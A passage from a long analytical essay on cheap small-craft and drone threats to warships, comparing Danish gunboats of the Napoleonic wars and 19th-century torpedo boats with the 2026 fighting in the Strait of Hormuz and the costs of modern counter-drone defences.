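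Distance also makes a ship harder to find, and this is probably its main value now. A Shahed takes about two hours to fly 370 kilometres. In that time a destroyer at 30 knots could move 111 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 39,000 square kilometres. If the ship is only 60 kilometres away, the flight takes about 20 minutes and the circle shrinks to about 1,000 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the distance. An attacker can avoid the problem by watching the ship or steering the weapon during the flight, as Ukraine's operators steer their boats.

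The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, judged in its *Iran Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) that Iran struggled to hit moving ships reliably in the Gulf but could find fixed sites on land. Five days later, Iran fired missiles and drones at two air bases in Jordan, hundreds of kilometres away. Nour News, an Iranian outlet, argued that this attack showed the limits of relying on distance for protection, according to the institute's *Iran Update, August 31, 2026* (2026). The attack did show that Iran could reach distant bases, but these were fixed targets, and American officials said that defenders had intercepted nearly everything.

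So distance still protects a ship from an attacker with poor scouts, as long as the ship can operate elsewhere. It doesn't work in the Strait of Hormuz, which is less than 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Merchant ships bound for the Gulf have no other route, and a warship that stays outside the strait can do little to protect them. In April 2026, Iranian crews in small, fast boats seized two container ships near the strait while the American navy was blockading Iran from outside it (Insurance Journal, 2026). A navy can blockade a coast from a distance, but its warships have to enter the strait to gain sea control there.

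### Sailing in company

A warship that could not avoid narrow waters could at least bring other warships for support. When the *Barrosa* and the *Narcissus* got under way in Hampton Roads, the gunboats attacking the *Junon* withdrew. In Danish waters, the British escorted large convoys through the Sound and the Great Belt throughout the war, whenever the season allowed. Even at Saltholm, where the British suffered their worst loss to gunboats, the Danes captured only about one merchant ship in six, and the convoys continued.

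The Danes used escorts too. By 1810 they had trouble getting grain to Copenhagen from the south of the country, because British warships caught vessels that passed outside the island of Møn. So they sent the grain in smaller vessels through the shallows inside the island, escorted by gunboats, which worked well in water where a frigate would have been useless. The capital's grain supply then became steady.

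Modern escorts can come to one another's aid without wind, and they can also share what their radars detect.

Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, told CNN that small boats sit so low in the water that radar often detects them too late, so the Americans need helicopters and drones to track them. *Iran's 'mosquito fleet' means its battered navy still has bite* (Kent) gives his argument at length. The late detection is largely due to the curve of the earth. A radar 20 metres above the water can see a boat one metre high at no more than about 22 kilometres, a distance a Magura at full speed covers in 17 minutes. From a helicopter at 1,000 metres, the limit is about 130 kilometres, which gives well over an hour of extra warning. Waves also hide small boats, so the real distances are shorter.

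Warships and aircraft share their radar tracks over data links, so every ship in the group can see what a helicopter's radar detects. Some American ships can fire at a target that only another ship's radar has detected. Sharing tracks also helps stop two crews from wasting shots on the same drone while another gets past.

Escorts can still run out of time and shots. The hypothetical ship with 12 shots stopped about 11 drones, and 15 arriving together were enough on average to disable it. Three such ships that covered one another perfectly would stop about 32, so the attacker would need about 37 to disable one of them. The 22 extra drones would cost $770,000 at $35,000 each, while the two extra destroyers would cost $5 billion. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, since destroyers have other uses and getting 37 drones to arrive within the same minute is much harder than getting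 15 to do so. Even so, adding escorts is clearly an expensive way to defend against larger swarms.

It is also hard to have enough escorts. Kaushal expected that protecting merchant shipping across the whole area would take many warships, while Iran needed only enough hits to make insurers and shipowners reconsider. He said this in May 2026, just after the Americans had paused their first attempt to guide ships through the strait, which had gotten two American-flagged merchant ships out.

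The Americans did much better than that over the summer. According to CENTCOM's *U.S. Finishes Latest Strikes Against Iran* (2026), its forces had helped about 900 merchant ships through since early May. An Axios report cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that more than 500 ships used the southern channel under American protection in the thirty days to 25 August. Iranian drones or missiles hit about 2 percent of them, or around ten ships, but did not necessarily sink them.

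This was excellent compared with Saltholm, but Kaushal's point about insurers still applies. A ship that made ten such passages, each with an independent 2 percent risk, would have an 18 percent chance of being hit at least once. Protected traffic also averaged only about 17 ships a day, compared with roughly 130 a day through the strait before the war.

Two attacks in October show how much merchant ships depend on having a warship in the right place. On the night of 1 October, the French frigate *Languedoc* used its gun to destroy a drone that threatened the container ship *CMA CGM Champs-Elysées* in the Bab el-Mandeb. Less than two weeks later, a drone attack off Bulgaria sank the cargo ship *HS Dignity* and left 11 sailors missing. Shephard's *Navies need cheaper ways to defeat drones* cites both attacks to argue that cheaper defensive weapons will help merchant ships only if they are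 available where the ships need them.

Sailing with escorts is the old defence that has lasted best. It works better with engines and radar than it did under sail, and nobody has yet saturated the defences of a well-escorted group of modern warships. However, a navy has to find the escorts and keep them there for months.

### Boat raids and the Patuxent

Raiding was the aggressive alternative, and the British were good at it. In April 1808, boats from two British warships, supported by a brig, came under fire from a castle on the Jutland coast but brought out ten merchant vessels carrying supplies for Norway, with five men wounded. In August 1809, the *Lynx* found three armed Danish luggers, small sailing craft, in water too shallow for it. Its captain sent in a gun-brig and the ship's boats, and the Danes ran the luggers ashore and fled. The British refloated all three the next day without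 losing a man.

These raids cost little and often worked, but they could only catch boats that stayed where they were. At Norfolk in 1813, the 600 men sent to attack the American gunboats found them gone. The raids also never came close to ending the threat in Danish waters. Denmark-Norway kept its gunboats in many harbours, and they were still capturing British vessels in 1811.

The British had a longer hunt in Chesapeake Bay in 1814. Joshua Barney, an American officer, had persuaded the US Navy to build a flotilla of armed barges to fight British landing parties in shallow water. He left Baltimore in late May with eighteen vessels, and on 1 June a stronger British force chased them into a tributary of the Patuxent River. The flotilla held out there until 26 June, when it drove the British back and escaped into the Patuxent, but it could get no farther.

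The Naval Historical Center's editors describe the flotilla as neutralized, but note that the British had to keep ships there to guard it, so each side had vessels it could not use elsewhere. The British needed an army to destroy the flotilla. In August several thousand British soldiers landed at Benedict, on the Patuxent, and Barney's men blew up their boats as the British approached. The soldiers went on to burn Washington, so the flotilla was not their only target.

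### The strikes of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 American forces struck more than 80 targets in and around the Strait of Hormuz, including more than 60 small boats belonging to the Revolutionary Guards. The other targets included coastal radars, air defences and anti-ship missiles. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete New Round of Retaliatory Strikes Against Iran* (2026) described the strikes as a response to Iranian attacks on three merchant ships, which it called a violation of the ceasefire. American forces struck about 90 more targets the next day, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete Another Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026).

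The first round of strikes was not enough, and on 12 July U.S. forces struck small boats again, this time partly with one-way attack drone boats. CBS News' *U.S. uses sea drones in combat for first time* (2026) shows that the drone boats targeted a maintenance facility for submarines and ships. The largest navy in the conflict was now using small craft to raid a harbour, as British boat crews had done, but with no one aboard. By 22 July CENTCOM (2026) was reporting strikes for the twelfth night in a row. The strikes paused for a month after 29 July.

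How much difference 60 boats made depends on how many Iran had, which nobody outside Iran seems to know. Ynetnews' *Iran's Revolutionalry Guards 'mosquito fleet' is a serious threat* gives estimates from several hundred to several thousand. Sixty boats would be 12 percent of a fleet of 500 but 2 percent of a fleet of 3,000.

The estimates of earlier losses don't agree either. The Jamestown Foundation's *Assessing the State of Iran's Naval Infrastructure and Tactics* cites a report from early March that strikes on speedboat bases had destroyed as much as 70 percent of the boats. In April, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the figure at about half, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran's shadow fleet survives US strikes, still threatens Hormuz* (2026), which estimated that thousands remained. In the Financial Times' *The Iranian 'mosquito fleet' taking on the mighty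 US Navy* (2026), Kaushal said there was no evidence that the Americans had reduced this force as much as they wanted to. The estimate fell from 70 percent to half during a few weeks of bombing, which suggests that the first figure was a guess.

The July strikes did not end the threat to shipping. The Revolutionary Guards probably attacked a Kuwaiti-flagged tanker in the strait on 27 August, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 27, 2026* (2026). The number of reported attacks was higher in October and November than in any other month of the war, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026). On 24 November, *Four More Ships Attacked as Iran Widens Hormuz Crackdown to Tugboats* (Schuler, 2026) reported a recent run of ten strikes on tankers. There might have been even more attacks without the July strikes, and an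 increase in traffic would have given Iran more targets.

They did seem to change how Iran fought. On 30 August American forces hit two rocket launchers on Larak Island that were about to fire mines into the strait. Iran had usually laid mines from fast boats, which can place them more precisely. The Institute for the Study of War thought the change might mean that Iran now considered the boats too vulnerable to lay mines. It also cited a report that, with its radars damaged, Iran was relying on spotters in small boats, who drove up to ships to read their names.

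Destroying the radars may therefore have done more good than destroying the boats. The radars are fewer and harder to hide, and without one a drone crew has to search all the sea a moving ship could have reached. The 2 percent hit rate in August is consistent with this, though the American escorts also helped keep it low. The rise in attacks that autumn suggests that the benefit didn't last, or that Iran found other ways to locate ships.

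Eric Lob, a political scientist quoted in Newsweek's *Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026), points out that uncrewed craft, such as the drone boats Iran has used to lay mines, let it keep operating in the strait with less risk to its people. If the July strikes worked partly by frightening crews, that effect will fade as uncrewed boats replace crewed ones.

### Why small craft survive bombing

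Speedboats can go almost anywhere, so they are harder to find than a frigate in harbour, which is over a hundred metres long and has a berth the enemy already knows about. Iran keeps some speedboats in sea caves, and many are too small to show up reliably on satellite pictures. The Revolutionary Guards also use fishing dhows for work such as laying mines, and an aircrew can't safely bomb every dhow in the Gulf.

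The boats are also deliberately affordable and quick to replace in wartime, according to a Hudson Institute report that Kent quotes. The Americans sank most of Iran's large warships, but most of those belonged to the regular armed forces, as Kasapoglu explains in *Strait of Hormuz Under Pressure*. The Revolutionary Guards had a separate fleet of small craft for fighting in the strait, and much of it survived.

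Weapons on land are at least as hard to find. A truck carrying Shahed-type drones looks much like any other truck until it launches them, and then it can drive away. Iran's missile launchers are also mobile, and it can hide them along hundreds of miles of mountainous coast. Even a successful strike can have only a temporary effect. *For Iran, Flexing Control Over Waterway Is New Deterrent* (Mazzetti, Entous and Barnes, 2026) reports that Iran had access to half its launchers when the April ceasefire began, then recovered about 100 more from underground fortifications. American officials estimated that it still had about 40 percent of its attack drones and more than 60 percent of its launchers.

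Raids on bases can still reduce attacks for a month or so, and they work well against large or fixed targets such as radars, workshops and fuel stores. They are a poor way to eliminate the small craft themselves, because the attacker has to find nearly all of them and the boats that survive the first raids are likely to be the best hidden.

### The risk of widening the war

A fleet that keeps its distance or relies on escorts lets the enemy decide whether to attack. Striking a base escalates the conflict more, because it usually means attacking a country's territory, often before the boats there have done anything. It also gives the other side a reason to use its boats and drones early, while it still has them.

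American forces hit two rocket launchers on Larak Island, and Iran responded the same day by firing at the two bases in Jordan. *Iranian Oil Tankers In The Cross Hairs Of New U.S. Campaign* (Altman, 2026) reports that by 2 September President Trump had adopted a "tanker-for-a-tanker" policy and American forces had struck at least two Iranian oil tankers. On 8 September, after the latest missile attacks on an American warship, they destroyed five more (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Destroys Five More IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Navy Warship*). The strike on Larak was not the only cause of this escalation, since the blockade and sanctions were also pushing both governments towards it. Still, within ten days a dispute about two launchers had spread to a third country and to oil tankers.

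The British attack on Copenhagen in 1807 had gone wrong in a similar way on a larger scale. Denmark-Norway was neutral, and the British wanted to prevent Napoleon from getting its fleet. They succeeded, but the attack brought Denmark-Norway into the war against them for more than six years.

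## Destroying small attackers cheaply

Distance, escorts and raids reduce the number of attackers that reach a ship, but they don't change what the ship spends to destroy each one that does. In April 2024 Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, wanted that cost to fall to tens of thousands of dollars a shot against drones. He said that more than $100,000 was "getting too expensive", according to a press report in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026), a background paper for Congress. A shot from any gun on a sailing frigate cost far less than that.

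### Grapeshot, carronades and ships' boats

A frigate's crew could fire grapeshot at a gunboat instead of a solid ball. A grapeshot round for a British 32-pounder held nine balls of about three pounds each. Gunboat rowers sat in the open, and wounding a few men on one side would slow the boat and swing it off course, so the gunner did not need to hit the hull. At shorter range, crews used canister, a tin packed with many smaller balls. A round of grapeshot or canister cost a few shillings in iron and powder.

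Carronades suited this work because they were light, quick to load and needed only a few men each. But neither carronades nor grapeshot had much effect beyond a few hundred yards, so this cheap defence kept gunboats at a distance without destroying many of them. Keeping them at a distance still helped protect the ship. At Norfolk, the American crews who stayed out of reach of the *Junon*'s carronades did the ship little harm.

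A warship could destroy gunboats more reliably with its own rowing boats, the largest of which could carry a small carronade in the bow. In the biggest such attack, on 14 December 1814, about 45 British boats with roughly 1,000 men rowed up to five becalmed American gunboats on Lake Borgne, a shallow stretch of water east of New Orleans. They boarded the gunboats one after another and captured all five.

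The boats already belonged to the fleet, so this was probably the cheapest way anyone found to get rid of gunboats. But British casualties were high, with 17 killed and 77 wounded. That is about 19 for each gunboat, close to the 20 they had suffered in taking gunboat No. 121 in Delaware Bay. The British boats also needed flat water, as the gunboats did.

### Torpedo boats against battleships

Steam engines ended the gunboat's advantage in a calm, but by the 1870s small craft had a much more dangerous weapon, the torpedo. The earliest version was the spar torpedo, an explosive charge on a long pole, which the crew had to push against the enemy's hull. The British engineer Robert Whitehead then developed a torpedo that propelled itself. By the mid-1880s it could run about 600 yards at more than 20 knots and blow a hole below a battleship's armour.

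In 1864, during the American Civil War, the crew of a small steam launch sank the Confederate ironclad *Albemarle* with a spar torpedo. Russia made more use of such boats in the next decade. It had hardly any fleet on the Black Sea when it went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1877, because a treaty had banned one until 1871. That May, Russian launches with spar torpedoes sank an Ottoman armoured ship on the Danube. In January 1878, launches under Stepan Makarov sank a steamer at Batum with Whitehead torpedoes, after a larger ship had carried them within reach. (The frigate *Admiral Makarov*, which Ukrainian drone boats hit at Sevastopol in 2022, has his name.)

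In France, the Jeune École, or "Young School", a group of officers and writers, turned these successes into a plan for a whole navy. France could not afford to match Britain in battleships. The school's leader, Admiral Théophile Aube, wanted torpedo boats to drive the British away from the French coast while fast cruisers attacked their merchant ships. For the price of one battleship, France could buy several dozen torpedo boats, any of which might sink it. *From a Prestige Fleet to the Jeune Ecole* (Canuel, 2018) compares the uncertainty of that period with today's, because in both, politicians and admirals had to judge expensive new technology while weaker navies looked for ways to counter stronger ones.

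Journalists eagerly took up the cause. According to The Naval Review's *What does the French ‘Jeune Ecole’ theory teach us to help set*, a press freedom law of 1881 had opened naval strategy to writers with no training in it, and the public and some members of parliament embraced their simpler arguments. The most influential was Gabriel Charmes, who wanted to split the battleship's weapons between two kinds of small boat, one carrying torpedoes and the other a single gun. When Aube became navy minister in 1886, he held back battleship construction and ordered many torpedo boats.

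The first difficulties came in exercises that year, when the small boats struggled in open water and wore out their crews. In early 1889 two of them capsized. The navy had also built one of Charmes's gun-carrying boats and found that it rolled too much to aim. Roosevelt made the same complaint about the American gunboats of 1813.

### Quick-firing guns, nets and destroyers

Battleships of the 1870s had no good way to hit a fast boat. Their heaviest guns took two minutes or more to reload. In 1881 the Royal Navy asked manufacturers for a gun that could fire a six-pound shell at least twelve times a minute with a crew of three. The Hotchkiss and Nordenfelt companies both supplied one within a few years.

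A boat doing 20 knots covers about 675 yards a minute. If gunners could start hitting it at 2,000 yards and it had to come within 600 to fire its torpedo, they had about two minutes. In that time a heavy gun might fire once, while one new gun could fire some 25 shells and six could fire 150. Those 150 shells together weighed less than a single shell from the biggest guns afloat.

Torpedo boats could avoid most of those shells by attacking at night, so navies fitted electric searchlights. These lit up boats at a distance but also revealed the ship's position to every other boat. Crews at anchor hung steel nets from booms along the ship's sides to catch torpedoes. A ship could not fight or steam fast with its nets out, and torpedo makers soon added net cutters. Russia has used a similar defence against Ukrainian drone boats, stretching floating barriers across the entrances to Sevastopol harbour.

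The most successful answer to the torpedo boat was another small ship. Britain's first "torpedo catchers" were too slow to catch torpedo boats. In 1893 Britain launched the *Havock*, a "torpedo boat destroyer" of about 240 tons that could do nearly 27 knots and carried quick-firing guns, and it ordered more than forty such ships within about three years. The *Havock* cost about £36,000 and a battleship about £1 million, so three destroyers would have added roughly 11 percent to the price of the battleship they protected. Destroyers could also fire torpedoes, so navies soon used them in place of torpedo boats.

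Destroyers became expensive. They had to cross oceans with the fleet and fight other destroyers, so each generation was larger than the last. The *Swift* of 1907 displaced more than 2,000 tons and cost over six times as much as the *Havock*. The American destroyers that Iran attacked in 2026 cost $2.5 billion each and descend from ships first built as a cheap defence against small boats.

Small torpedo craft had most of their successes against ships at anchor. In 1891 two Chilean vessels, somewhat larger than torpedo boats, sank the ironclad *Blanco Encalada* in harbour. In February 1904 ten Japanese destroyers surprised the Russian fleet outside Port Arthur and fired 16 torpedoes. Three hit, damaging two battleships and a cruiser, all of which the Russians repaired. The Japanese did better the following year at Tsushima, where 58 destroyers and torpedo boats attacked at night and helped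 finish off several ships of a Russian fleet that Japanese battleships had already beaten in daylight.

Fear of torpedo boats could cause harm even when there were none. In October 1904 the same Russian fleet, on its way to Asia, fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea because its crews mistook them for Japanese torpedo boats. The Russians killed two fishermen and hit one of their own cruisers.

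The torpedo boat had about fifteen years as a cheap threat to battleships, from 1878 to the first destroyers. That estimate is generous, because quick-firing guns were already entering service when Aube placed his orders. Major navies fought each other little in those years, so nobody knows how a French attack on a British squadron in 1884, for example, would have gone.

Small, unprotected boats lost their advantage fairly quickly, but the torpedo lasted much longer, and the cost of defending against it kept rising. France went back to building battleships but kept the torpedo in a prominent place, according to *French Torpedo Development before 1914* (2021). In 1906, 12-pounders had been enough to protect the *Dreadnought*, but by 1914 torpedoes could run several thousand yards, and battleships needed six-inch guns to stop the vessels that fired them. Submarines also carried torpedoes by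 then, and light guns and searchlights could do little against submarines.

### Guns and rockets

The table compares the main low-cost defences against drones. Costs cover only what a ship uses up with each shot, not the weapon or its crew. Prices for shells, the Coyote and the Sting are common estimates rather than official figures.

| Defence | Cost per shot | Range against drones | How quickly it can engage | Main limits at sea | Record |
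|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-inch gun, fuzed shells | A few thousand dollars | A few miles | 16 to 20 shells a minute | Short range; several shells per drone | Combat |
| Laser-guided rocket | Under $20,000 to about $35,000 | About 3 miles from the surface, more from aircraft | One for each laser at a time | Cloud and fog | Combat from aircraft; mostly trials at sea |
| Coyote interceptor | About $100,000 | About 6 miles | 4 or 8 in a launcher | Few shots | Combat on land; installed on destroyers |
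| Sting interceptor | About $2,500 | Ten miles or more | Usually one per pilot | Wind and rain | Combat on land; reported success from a drone boat |
| Laser | $1 to $10 | 1 mile to a few miles | One drone at a time | Rain, fog, haze | Trials at sea; combat on land |
| Microwave weapon | Little more than fuel | A mile or two | Many small drones at once | May damage friendly electronics | Mostly trials |

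Guns are the closest modern equivalent of the old quick-firers. A proximity fuze detonates the shell when it passes near a drone, so the fragments can hit the drone even if the shell misses. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, calls guns an effective and affordable defence at short range. American ships nevertheless used them sparingly in the Red Sea. By January 2025, US naval and air forces had shot down an estimated 480 Houthi drones, but the navy had fired only 160 five-inch shells. If each kill took five shells, those shells would account for 32 of the drones.

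Crews had good reason to prefer missiles. The commander of the destroyer *Carney* said many engagements lasted between 9 and 20 seconds. A drone flying at 100 knots takes 12 minutes to cover 20 nautical miles but less than two minutes to cover three. A captain who waits for it to come within gun range saves up to $2 million but loses most of the time available for a second or third shot if the first misses. In June 2025 a drone came within 100 yards of an American destroyer, according to Naval News' *Mystery U.S. Navy Launcher Identified as Upgraded Coyote Missile Launcher*.

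American ships have the Phalanx gun for the last mile. It holds around 1,550 rounds and fires about 75 a second, so it can fire for about 20 seconds before the crew must reload it. Those 20 seconds are enough to deal with several drones, but not a long attack.

The navy has also tried to give its guns more range with a guided "hypervelocity" shell. It dropped the project from its 2022 budget request but later tested the shell again, before the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* and its escorts deployed. The Office of Naval Research's *Precision Fire Control and Low-Cost Interceptors* lists the shell among weapons for testing against stand-in targets. Past estimates put its cost at nearly $100,000 a round, which is about LaPlante's limit.

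Guided rockets are a better bargain. The American version, APKWS, adds a laser seeker to an old 2.75-inch unguided rocket. Someone has to keep a laser pointed at the drone until the rocket arrives. Pettyjohn and Campbell put the price at under $20,000, but that may cover only the guidance kit, since estimates for the whole rocket run to about $35,000. American fighters have shot down Houthi drones with these rockets, so APKWS is among the few cheap weapons that have already worked over the sea.

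A $20,000 rocket costs a little over half as much as a $35,000 drone, and two rockets cost slightly more than the drone. Counting only the rockets, this nearly restores the cost balance, but the fighter that fires them also needs an airfield or carrier and burns thousands of dollars of fuel an hour.

### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone flies into the attacking drone or explodes beside it. The best record of American interceptors comes from land. Between October 2023 and February 2024, a US Army brigade defended eight bases in the Middle East and shot down 93 of about 115 drones. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, every new prototype the brigade tried in combat failed, though these weapons had easily beaten imitation drones in tests at home. The soldiers went back to established weapons, mostly the Coyote, a small jet-powered interceptor.

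The crews' job was easier because the drones usually came in ones and twos. The largest attack was five Shaheds, about 15 minutes apart. One base, which shot down 39 drones in a row, also had the advantage of a radar that could detect them from 12 miles away. Most of the radars reached only four miles, which gave the crew less than a minute's warning. Cheap interceptors only help if the crew recognizes the target. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, after the crew had dismissed its radar trace as possibly birds or trash.

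The navy began putting Coyotes on destroyers after the Red Sea fighting. TWZ's *Coyote, Roadrunner Loitering Drone Interceptors To Arm U.S. Navy Destroyers* reported that the *Ford*'s escorts would carry both the Coyote and the Roadrunner, another jet-powered interceptor. The original ship launcher held four Coyotes, and the version on the *Carl M. Levin* holds eight. Eight Coyotes could save several expensive missiles on a normal day, but they would run out quickly against 30 drones. Forces on land have fired Coyotes at drones in the war with Iran, but the navy does not seem to have announced a successful interception from a ship.

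A Coyote also costs about $100,000, roughly three times as much as a Shahed. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*, even supposedly affordable American interceptors often cost many times more than their targets, while Ukraine has several that cost the same as their targets or less.

The Sting, a small Ukrainian interceptor with electric motors, costs about as much as a good laptop. Ukraine could use 13 of them on one Shahed and still spend less than Russia spent on the Shahed. The Sting's main weakness against a large attack is that a pilot has to steer it through a camera, and each chase can take several minutes. More pilots or more automation would help. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told lawmakers in April 2026 that the American army had bought 13,000 low-cost interceptor drones, so the army seems to have accepted the Ukrainian argument about price.

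### Lasers and microwaves

Lasers cost the least per shot. In a 2021 estimate that the Congressional Research Service reprints, the navy put the cost at $1.15 for a 60-kilowatt laser and $9.20 for a 480-kilowatt one. The laser runs on the ship's electricity, so only fuel and breakdowns limit how many shots it can fire.

The navy estimated that a 60-kilowatt laser would cost about $100 million, including integration with the ship. If each drone it destroyed would otherwise have required a $2 million missile, the laser would pay for itself after 50 drones. If a $20,000 rocket would have been enough, the laser would have to destroy 5,000 drones, about ten times as many as American forces shot down in the Red Sea by January 2025. This comparison is slightly unfair to the laser because it leaves out the purchase price of other ship weapon systems, which the navy says is also $70 million to $150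 million. Even so, comparing the laser only with missiles, and not with rockets and guns, overstates its savings.

Lasers also take time to destroy a drone, because the beam has to stay on one spot until it burns through. The Congressional Research Service says this takes several seconds, plus several more to turn to the next target. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a study of land bases published in July 2026, gives a figure of tens of seconds. A drone at 100 knots crosses the last two nautical miles in 72 seconds. In that time, a laser that needs 10 seconds for each drone can stop seven, and one that needs 30 can stop two.

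Rain and fog can stop a laser from working, and the water vapour and salt in sea air also weaken the beam. A drone flying straight at the ship causes thermal blooming, in which the beam heats the same column of air for so long that the air spreads and weakens it. Most tests have used drones that crossed in front of the ship, which avoids this problem, but attackers usually fly straight in.

The American navy put its first working laser on a ship in the Persian Gulf in 2014. *Containerized Variant Of Navy's Drone-Swatting HELIOS Laser Being Pushed By Congress* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the navy still had only one ship with a laser that could destroy drones, the destroyer *Preble*, which carries HELIOS. The *Preble* has shot down drones in tests, and in April the navy disclosed that it had tested a smaller laser on a carrier. Seven other destroyers had a weaker laser that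 dazzles cameras, which would not affect a basic Shahed because it has no camera. Admiral Daryl Caudle, who now heads the navy, said in January 2025 that the navy should be "embarrassed" by its slow progress. Israel is further along with lasers on land, and its military says they shot down drones from Lebanon in 2024.

High-power microwave weapons damage a drone's electronics instead of burning its body. One pulse can disable many drones, so these weapons might solve the problem of saturation, which lasers do not. Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that other weapons should "thin the herd" first and leave the microwaves as the last line of defence.

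However, Pettyjohn and Campbell limit the claim about swarms to drones in the two lightest of the American military's five size groups, which go up to about 55 pounds. A Shahed weighs around 440 pounds. Microwave weapons also have a range of only a few kilometres, so a crew would have little time to try anything else if the pulse failed, and the pulse might damage the ship's own electronics. The Congressional Budget Office described both lasers and microwave weapons as still in development in the United States.

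### Interceptors in containers and on drone boats

The navy is now seeking cheaper weapons that it can add to existing ships. In June 2024 it asked industry for a weapon that could destroy larger drones, including Shahed-sized ones, more cheaply than its existing air defences can (DefenseScoop, 2024). In September 2026 it made a more specific request, for the Naval Affordable Interceptor. According to InternetUA, which cites USNI News, the navy wants a container that holds at least 60 missiles and can sit on a ship's deck without permanent modifications. The manufacturer would have to produce 500 missiles a year and have the system in service within 12 months of a contract.

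Some of a destroyer's 96 or so launch tubes hold weapons for attacking targets on land, so sixty extra interceptors would greatly increase the number it can carry. A manufacturer making 500 missiles a year could fill eight containers a year. So far this is only a plan. The navy had named no candidate missile, and InternetUA gives no target price, so it is too early to know how affordable the interceptor will be. A deck container would also need to work with the ship's radar, which already guides its other missiles.

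On 19 October 2026 the Pentagon announced a search for drone boats that can shoot down drones. According to *Pentagon Launches 120-Day “Sprint” to Field Counter-UAS Armed USVs* (Johnston, 2026), the boats must be ready within 120 days, by mid-February 2027, and must carry existing weapons such as guided rockets, Hellfire missiles or Stingers. They must hit low-flying drones from more than three nautical miles away, travel at least 200 nautical miles and cruise at 10 knots or more. They would navigate autonomously, but people would supervise the use of weapons. The prize competition offers up to $40 million for this part, and another $200 million is available for later prototypes and production.

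Such boats could meet drones before they came near the warship, and the navy could accept losing a few. They would also give the defender more launchers that can fire at the same time, which matters against a mass attack. Whether they would save money depends on the weapon. Guided rockets are cheap enough, but firing Stingers would still cost several hundred thousand dollars per Shahed. At ten knots, the boats would also be too slow to keep up with a destroyer in a hurry, so they would be more useful for guarding a strait or a harbour than for travelling with a fleet.

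Ukraine already has boats of this kind. On 19 April 2026 its drone forces reported that a Sting launched from a drone boat had destroyed a Shahed, which they called a world first (Ioanes, 2026, *In first, Ukrainian unmanned vessel launches interceptor to knock out Shahed drone*). The purpose was to protect cities such as Odesa from the many Shaheds that approach over the Black Sea. By August Ukraine had a larger boat, the Magura MV11, that could stay at sea for days as a floating anti-drone battery, according to *Ukraine's Newest USV Is A Super Sized Mothership Packed With Anti-Drone Interceptors* (Trevithick, 2026).

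One reported interception does not prove that this works regularly. Still, a $2,500 interceptor on an uncrewed boat is about as close as anyone has come to the frigate's armed rowing boats, and it avoids the casualties that made those boats so painful to use.

### Whether attackers can adapt as cheaply

The main objection to all these defences is that attackers can adapt, often for very little money. The militants who attacked American bases in 2023 spent almost nothing to program their drones to follow the corridors that American aircraft used for landing, and flew some of them less than 100 feet above the ground, where most radars could not detect them. Shaheds can also fly higher, out of machine-gun range. The Congressional Budget Office expects equipment for defending a base to last only four or five years, partly because drones are changing so fast. A well-defended base needs $74 million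 of equipment, so replacing it all on that schedule would cost about $15 million to $18 million a year.

But defenders can also make cheap changes. The army brigade first required crews to identify a drone by sight or by its signals before firing, which took too long. It then let them fire at anything that flew like a known drone and was heading towards the base in airspace where no American aircraft should be. In the Red Sea, the navy at first needed nearly 40 days to analyse the radar records of an engagement and send lessons back to the ships, but by the end it needed two days.

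Changing the drone itself is usually more expensive than changing its route. Russia has built jet-powered Shaheds that can outrun many interceptor drones, but a jet engine costs more than a propeller engine. A drone can carry a reflective or heat-resistant coating against lasers, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this can add cost and weight. A heavier drone carries less explosive or has a shorter range. Torpedo boats also became more expensive as they gained bigger hulls for rough seas and more speed to survive quick-firing guns, and they eventually developed into destroyers.

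Even a defence that won't work forever can therefore be useful if it forces the attacker to buy a more expensive weapon. Suppose a faster drone costs $100,000 instead of $35,000. The attacker can then afford only about a third as many, which makes it harder to saturate a ship. But if the ship has to go back to $2 million missiles to stop them, each shot costs 20 times as much as the drone, and the attacker comes out ahead.

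Premise 5 is already doubtful for slow drones over land, because interceptors that cost less than a Shahed have destroyed many of them. It still mostly holds at sea. The cheap weapons that have proven themselves in combat there are guns, which reach only a few miles, and rockets fired from aircraft, which a lone frigate may not have overhead. A small interceptor built to hit propeller-driven aircraft may also not stop a drone boat.

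## From a single fight to a long war

Denmark-Norway won many of its gunboat fights but lost the war. In the Treaty of Kiel of January 1814, it gave Norway to the king of Sweden and the North Sea island of Heligoland to Britain. A bigger flotilla would probably not have changed this. The Danes made peace because a Swedish army had marched into Holstein, the king's southern duchy, the month before, and gunboats could do little against an army on land.

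### What two hundred gunboats achieved

Modern summaries of the war repeat the same totals, which seem to come from adding up separate accounts, including James's history and Digby Smith's *The Greenhill Napoleonic Wars Data Book* (1998).

| | Denmark-Norway | British side |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 503 | 91 |
| Wounded | 382 | 386 |
| Captured | 2,439 | Not given |
| Missing | Not given | 48 |
| Total given | 3,502 | 550 |
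| Ships captured | 75 | 14 |
| Ships destroyed or scuttled | 3 | None listed |

These figures are a poor measure of how well the gunboats did. Neither column adds up to its total. The 75 ships probably include the fleet the British seized at Copenhagen in 1807, before most of the gunboats existed. The British column lists no prisoners, though the Danes took the crews of at least eight warships, and its 14 ships can't include all the merchant vessels, since the Danes took about a dozen at Saltholm alone. One battle in March 1808, in which the British destroyed the last Danish ship of the line, accounts for 143 of the Danish killed and wounded.

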